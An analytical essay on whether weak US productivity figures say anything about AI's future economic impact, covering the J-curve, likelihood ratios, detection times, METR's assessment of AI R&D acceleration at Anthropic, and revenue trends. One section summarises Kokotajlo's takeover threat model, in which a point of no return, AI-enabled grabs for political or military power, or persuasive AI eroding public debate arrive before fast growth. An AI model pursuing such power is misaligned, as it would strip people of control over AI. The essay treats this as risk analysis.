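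The forecast's mechanism has the weakest support. If firms were now earning a return on years of uncounted reorganization, TFP should be growing faster, as it did when factories rebuilt around electric motors in the 1920s. So far, utilization-adjusted TFP growth has risen only slightly, and most of the pickup has come from capital and utilization. The extra capital may be a delayed payoff too, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected some of the lag to come from the time it takes to build enough of a new technology. But buying equipment is the easier part of the process they described, and statisticians already count it.

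Luck's one caveat is that the statistics may be dramatically mismeasuring intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it plausible that AI, like computers, would come with about ten dollars of hidden assets for every dollar of hardware. Four technology companies alone are on course to invest $650 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Kelly Education, largely because they expect AI use to keep growing. At a ten-to-one ratio, that single year of spending would require at least $6.5 trillion of redesigned processes and trained staff, more than a fifth of annual US output. Firms have built far less than that so far. Either AI needs much less reorganization per dollar of hardware than computers did, or most of the reorganization has not started.

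## What weak statistics can and cannot show about AI's future impact

If most of the reorganization that AI requires has not started, we should expect modest productivity figures whether AI turns out to matter a little or a lot. How far the figures should change anyone's mind depends on how probable they are under each view of AI's future. A likelihood ratio is one of these probabilities divided by the other. Suppose growth of 2 to 3 percent has a 30 percent chance if one theory is true and a 10 percent chance if its rival is true. The ratio is 3, so seeing that growth should triple the odds of the first theory against its rival. If the chance is 30 percent under both theories, the odds shouldn't change.

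### Four hypotheses

Most positions on how AI will affect annual growth in output per hour are close to one of these:

- Small effect: AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year and never much more.
- Delayed boost: after a lag, AI adds 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two, as past general-purpose technologies did.
- Delayed surge: AI eventually adds 5 to 10 points a year, which is outside modern experience, but bottlenecks hold it back for now.
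- Current surge: AI is already adding 5 points a year or more.

Carollo and colleagues think that most of the transition is still ahead and that large, lasting effects are likely, which is close to the delayed-boost view.

The table shows the probability, under each hypothesis, of growth between 2 and 3 percent, a range that includes the latest year's 2.4 percent. These illustrative probabilities assume that growth would average 1.5 percent without AI and that annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The last column shows the updated probability of each hypothesis for someone who initially gave each a 25 percent chance.

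| Hypothesis | AI's assumed effect by 2026 | Expected growth | Chance of growth between 2% and 3% | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 0.2 points | 1.7% | 26% | 25% | 30% |
| Delayed boost | 0.5 points | 2.0% | 30% | 25% | 34% |
| Delayed surge | 0.5 points | 2.0% | 30% | 25% | 34% |
| Current surge | 5 points | 6.5% | 2% | 25% | 2% |

The figures are strong evidence against only the current surge hypothesis, since growth in this range is 15 times as likely under either of the delayed hypotheses. Even the 2 percent is generous, because it assumes the statistics are missing a full point of growth, the most that seems plausible for 2026. Without that allowance, it would be about 0.2 percent.

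The data are much stronger evidence against a surge that has already reached full strength than against one that has just begun. If AI's effect had reached only 2 points by 2026 and were still rising, growth of 2 to 3 percent would have a 23 percent chance, almost as high as under the small effect.

The delayed boost and the delayed surge get identical numbers because their predictions are the same for 2026 and differ for the 2030s. A 2026 figure could distinguish between them only if one implied a larger effect in the early years, and the bottleneck models give no strong reason to expect that.

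Even really poor growth would have added very little support for the small effect. Growth of between 1 and 2 percent would have had a 32 percent chance under the small effect and a 30 percent chance under the delayed hypotheses. These chances are close because the predictions differ by only 0.3 points, while the noise is 1.2 points.

The assumption about growth without AI matters more. If new businesses and other changes since the pandemic have raised that growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, the observed range has a 32 percent chance under the small effect hypothesis and under each of the delayed hypotheses. The statistics therefore give someone who thinks AI had little to do with the pickup no reason to favor one of these hypotheses over another.

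### How long it takes to detect an effect

Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but slowly. The typical error in an average of n years is 1.2 divided by the square root of n. By a common rule of thumb, an effect stands out once it is at least twice that error, so:

years needed = (2 × 1.2 / effect)²

This assumes we know what growth would have been without AI. In practice, economists have to estimate it from earlier years, which are also noisy. The last column of the table assumes they use 12 earlier years, about the number between the financial crisis and the pandemic.

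| AI's effect on annual growth | Years needed if the old growth rate is known exactly | Years needed if it comes from 12 earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 64 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 points | 23 | No number is enough |
| 1 point | 6 | 11 |
| 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |

Small effects are impossible to confirm in the last column because the old average is uncertain by about 0.35 points, and new data can't reduce that uncertainty.

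The productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s, when average growth fell from 2.8 to 1.3 percent a year, provides a check on these numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the drop was 2.9 times its typical error, and the assumptions behind the table give the same result. So after 12 years, the evidence for a 1.5-point drop was clear but not overwhelming.

Even the waiting times in the table are a little optimistic, because after six years random variation would still leave a true 1-point effect below the detection threshold about half of the time. A pickup large enough to detect could also have a cause other than AI, as the one since 2022 probably does.

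If AI had begun adding one percentage point to growth when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, we could expect to detect it in the national totals between about 2028 and 2033. A 5-point effect would have been obvious within a year. The lack of a clear AI effect after four years is therefore evidence against the largest claims, but very little evidence for or against mid-sized ones.

### Whether slow growth predicts more slow growth

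Many people read weak figures in a simpler way. They assume that growth will stay slow because it has been slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this assumption in 2017 with US data going back to 1948. They asked how well average growth in one ten-year period predicted average growth in the next, and fitted this line for output per hour:

growth over the next ten years = 1.95 + 0.086 × growth over the last ten years

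The regression line predicts growth of 2.06 percent in the next decade after a decade of 1.3 percent growth, and 2.19 percent after a decade of 2.8 percent growth. A 1.5-point difference in past growth therefore changes the forecast by only 0.13 points. The line explains less than 1 percent of the variation in the next decade's growth (R² = 0.009). The results for total factor productivity were similar, with an R² of 0.023, or 0.030 after adjusting for utilization.

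The result is weaker than it looks because the 50 observations came from overlapping periods. The ten years starting in 1990 and the ten years starting in 1991 have nine years in common, so they are nearly the same observation. The period from 1948 to 2016 contains only six complete decades that don't overlap, which gives only five cases of one decade following another.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues were aware of the problem and also calculated the uncertainty with the observations grouped by decade. That raised the standard error of the 0.086 estimate from 0.177 to 0.284, which gives a plausible range of about −0.5 to 0.6 for the true value. At the top of that range, a decade with growth 1.5 points slower than usual would be followed by one about 1 point slower than usual. The data don't show that slow decades tend to follow each other, but they can't rule it out.

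That is still enough to undermine a confident forecast of stagnation. Growth since the start of 2017 has averaged about 2 percent, close to the 2.06 percent the line would have predicted, but the prediction's accuracy has little to do with AI. The line gives almost no weight to the last decade, so it just predicts the long-run average.

The regression supports optimists no more than pessimists. Output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year over the last ten years, so the regression predicts growth of about 2.1 percent a year for the next ten. No decade in the sample had growth outside modern experience, so we can't use the regression to estimate how likely such a decade is or to identify what would come before it.

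### Theories that can fit any result

Syverson warns that slow measured growth, even if it persists while businesses are using AI widely, would not show that AI has no effect on productivity, because the J-curve predicts slow measured growth at first.

Slow growth can't refute the J-curve, but a theory that fits weak and strong growth equally well gains support from neither. Suppose someone who believes in the J-curve gives strong growth a 50 percent chance next year, while someone who thinks AI does nothing gives it 30 percent. A person undecided between the two views should become 63 percent confident in the J-curve if growth is strong and 42 percent confident if it is weak.

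If strong growth raises confidence in the J-curve, weak growth must lower it. Weak growth would leave confidence unchanged only if it were equally likely under both theories, and then strong growth wouldn't be evidence for the J-curve either. Anyone who took the good figures for 2025 as a sign that the payoff had begun should therefore take a weak year as evidence against that, though perhaps not strong evidence.

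Supporters could make the J-curve easier to test by saying in advance how fast they think uncounted investment is growing and when the returns should appear.

The J-curve also doesn't favor rapid change over the normal-technology view. It fits the normal-technology view because organizations can adapt slowly while statistics miss the cost of adapting. It also fits a delayed surge, because it concerns the timing of measured growth and doesn't specify how large the eventual gain will be.

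But the two views imply different amounts of hidden growth. Suppose firms' uncounted investment in AI will eventually reach 5 percent of national output. The statistics would miss about 0.2 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour if that takes 25 years, as it might under the normal-technology view, and about 1 point if it takes five. The rough estimate for the years through 2025 was 0.1 to 0.3 points, which fits the slower pace, while the possible half point in 2026 is between the two. We would learn more about this dispute by directly measuring what firms spend on retraining and redesign than from another year of productivity data.

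### Why GDP may move too late

The discussion so far has been about predicting economic growth itself. Some people instead study growth to judge how close AI is to becoming dangerous or impossible to control, and they take a normal-looking economy as a sign that there is still plenty of time.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) argues against several common uses of world output in AI forecasting. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano had proposed that a "slow takeoff" would mean world output doubling in four years (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubled in a single year. Others had told Kokotajlo that transformative AI must be at least five years away because it would otherwise have had large economic effects already.

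What matters for safety, in Kokotajlo's view, is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. His argument has three steps:

1. Faster economic growth would be an effect of AI's capabilities, and would follow them after some delay.
2. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI's capabilities, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay.
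3. So unless someone can show that the capabilities and the delays are closely linked, there is no reason to expect the two events to come together.

He compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperature. In both cases, the effect gives some information about the cause, but that information comes late, and other factors also influence the effect.

Several of his scenarios depend on cost and speed. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction but far too expensive for ordinary jobs. Speeding up the world economy takes years because it requires designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, whereas gaining political or military power can take less time. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI to themselves, so its effects would hardly appear in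 the economy. Persuasive AI could also damage public debate so badly that societies can no longer agree on how to manage the technology.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader used population figures to argue that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, since growth should speed up there first, but thought most of his points still held. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

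The argument shows that dangerous capabilities could come before fast growth, but not that they probably will. Kokotajlo says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. The argument is strong because it assumes very little. If two events depend on different capabilities and different delays, anyone who treats the absence of one as assurance about the other has to explain why.

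Regulation could widen the gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine until it is powerful enough to upset politics. The world could then have very strong AI tools that don't make most people rich. In a discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a reader rightly concludes that such obstacles are a reason to expect slower economic effects but aren't evidence of how fast AI itself will improve.

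Although output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 1.2 percent in spring 2026, a warning sign unrelated to GDP appeared later that year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from AI that automates research.

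Output per hour is still the right thing to measure for readers who want to know whether AI will make people richer, however late it changes. Kokotajlo is addressing people who use that measure to decide whether AI is safe.

### Conflicting reports on AI research

If AI starts to speed up its own development, the delayed surge becomes more likely, and we might see the speedup inside AI companies long before it affects the wider economy. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

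METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The 95 percent confidence interval around this central estimate was 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

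Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, sets out the main qualifications:

- METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.
- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests.
- It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.
- Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work.

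Outsiders can't fully check the result either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusion unsurprising but accepts that the evidence from public models alone is less clear. It could reflect a single jump, with progress at the old pace before and after. The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

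Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would mean for researchers. She now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
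2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure would have to be higher, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to support her. But programmers in METR's earlier trial greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them, so agreement with self-reports is weak confirmation. Step 2 also depends heavily on how it weights researchers' work against experiments. If the two count equally, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires 6.3 times as much work from researchers. If researchers' work counts for three-quarters of the result and experiments for a quarter, it requires only 3.4 times as much.

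In Cotra's calculation, progress only doubles when researchers work ten times as fast, even in a laboratory full of people who are good at using AI. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed Anthropic's coding gains, and a reader made a similar observation in response, saying that AI lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before.

Cotra nonetheless thinks the acceleration could compound rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so this is the hardest part of the case for outsiders to judge.

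By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI is automating some parts of the process, but people remain involved.

Both findings could be true. One company may have learned to use AI in research sooner than another, which would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The measures also differ, since Anthropic's index covers test results and Google DeepMind assessed the whole research process. Neither source is ideal, because Google DeepMind was judging itself and METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

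These reports can still help separate the delayed surge from the delayed boost, which the productivity figures for 2026 did not. Suppose that, compared with the small effect or the delayed boost, a coming surge would make METR's finding twice as likely and Google DeepMind's finding two-thirds as likely. Together, the findings multiply the odds of a surge by 1.33. Starting from the last column of the first table, the probability of the delayed surge rises from 34 to 41 percent, and that of the delayed boost falls from 34 to 30 percent. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative, and someone who trusts one report much more than the other would get a different answer.

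### Revenue and the record of forecasts

AI companies' revenue is another early signal, and it is harder to dismiss than test scores because customers are spending their own money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. He attributes the acceleration largely to Anthropic, which has been growing faster than OpenAI and now makes up more of the total.

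This revenue is still small compared with the US economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, or about 0.3 percent of US output, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. But gross output counts all sales, including those to businesses that use AI to make something else.

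Revenue can't keep growing this fast for more than two or three years without a large effect on GDP. At the 2025 rate, $100 billion would become $470 billion after one year, $2.2 trillion after two and more than $10 trillion after three, about a third of the current US economy. A sharp slowdown at a few hundred billion dollars would fit the delayed boost, while continued growth into the trillions would be strong evidence for a surge. Revenue should therefore help distinguish the two sooner than productivity growth, which would take 6 to 11 years to confirm even a 1-point boost.

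The record of past forecasts also matters because it shows which kinds of surprise have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
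| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

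Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd says people would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

At least one forecast was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which described AI reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they predicted, and later revised the estimate to about 75 percent. Revenue, though, was higher than predicted. By Todd's account, the scenario had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

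Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects much better than its abilities, which they underestimated. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This makes it hard to treat weak statistics as proof that AI disappointed, because the people who expected those statistics were surprised by how good AI became. Each new capability is also a doubtful sign that rapid growth is close, since several years of capabilities arriving ahead of schedule have not obviously brought the economic effects forward.

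### What the early signals leave out

AI companies can use AI more easily than most businesses. Their work is mostly software, their employees understand the tools, and they don't have to wait for a regulator or a cautious customer before changing how they work. So a doubling of progress there is a poor guide to what a hospital or a building firm could achieve. It also adds little to national output directly, because so few people work in AI research. Any large gain in output has to come from other businesses using what the researchers produce.

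Test scores can mislead even about office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch wanted to know whether AI could automate its staff's jobs. It concluded "not yet" in October 2026, a month after models had reached 94 percent on its own FrontierMath test.

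The share of work tasks done with AI's help may be the most useful early signal for productivity in Todd's table. That share was 5.7 percent, which limits how much AI could have raised output per hour by the end of 2025. Even if AI had halved the time needed for all of those tasks, it would have saved only about 2.9 percent of all working time, or roughly 1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. At that level of use, AI could not have been adding 5 points a year to productivity growth, even if the statistics missed some of the gains.

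The share also becomes easier to interpret as it grows. Todd forecast that it would reach 12 percent by 2027 and thinks it could still be on track. If it does so by the end of that year, and AI also halves the time the additional tasks take, the extra saving would be about 3 percent of working time over two years, or 1.6 points a year. An effect of that size would be distinguishable from the noise in the national figures after about three years, if it lasted that long and people used the saved time to produce more.
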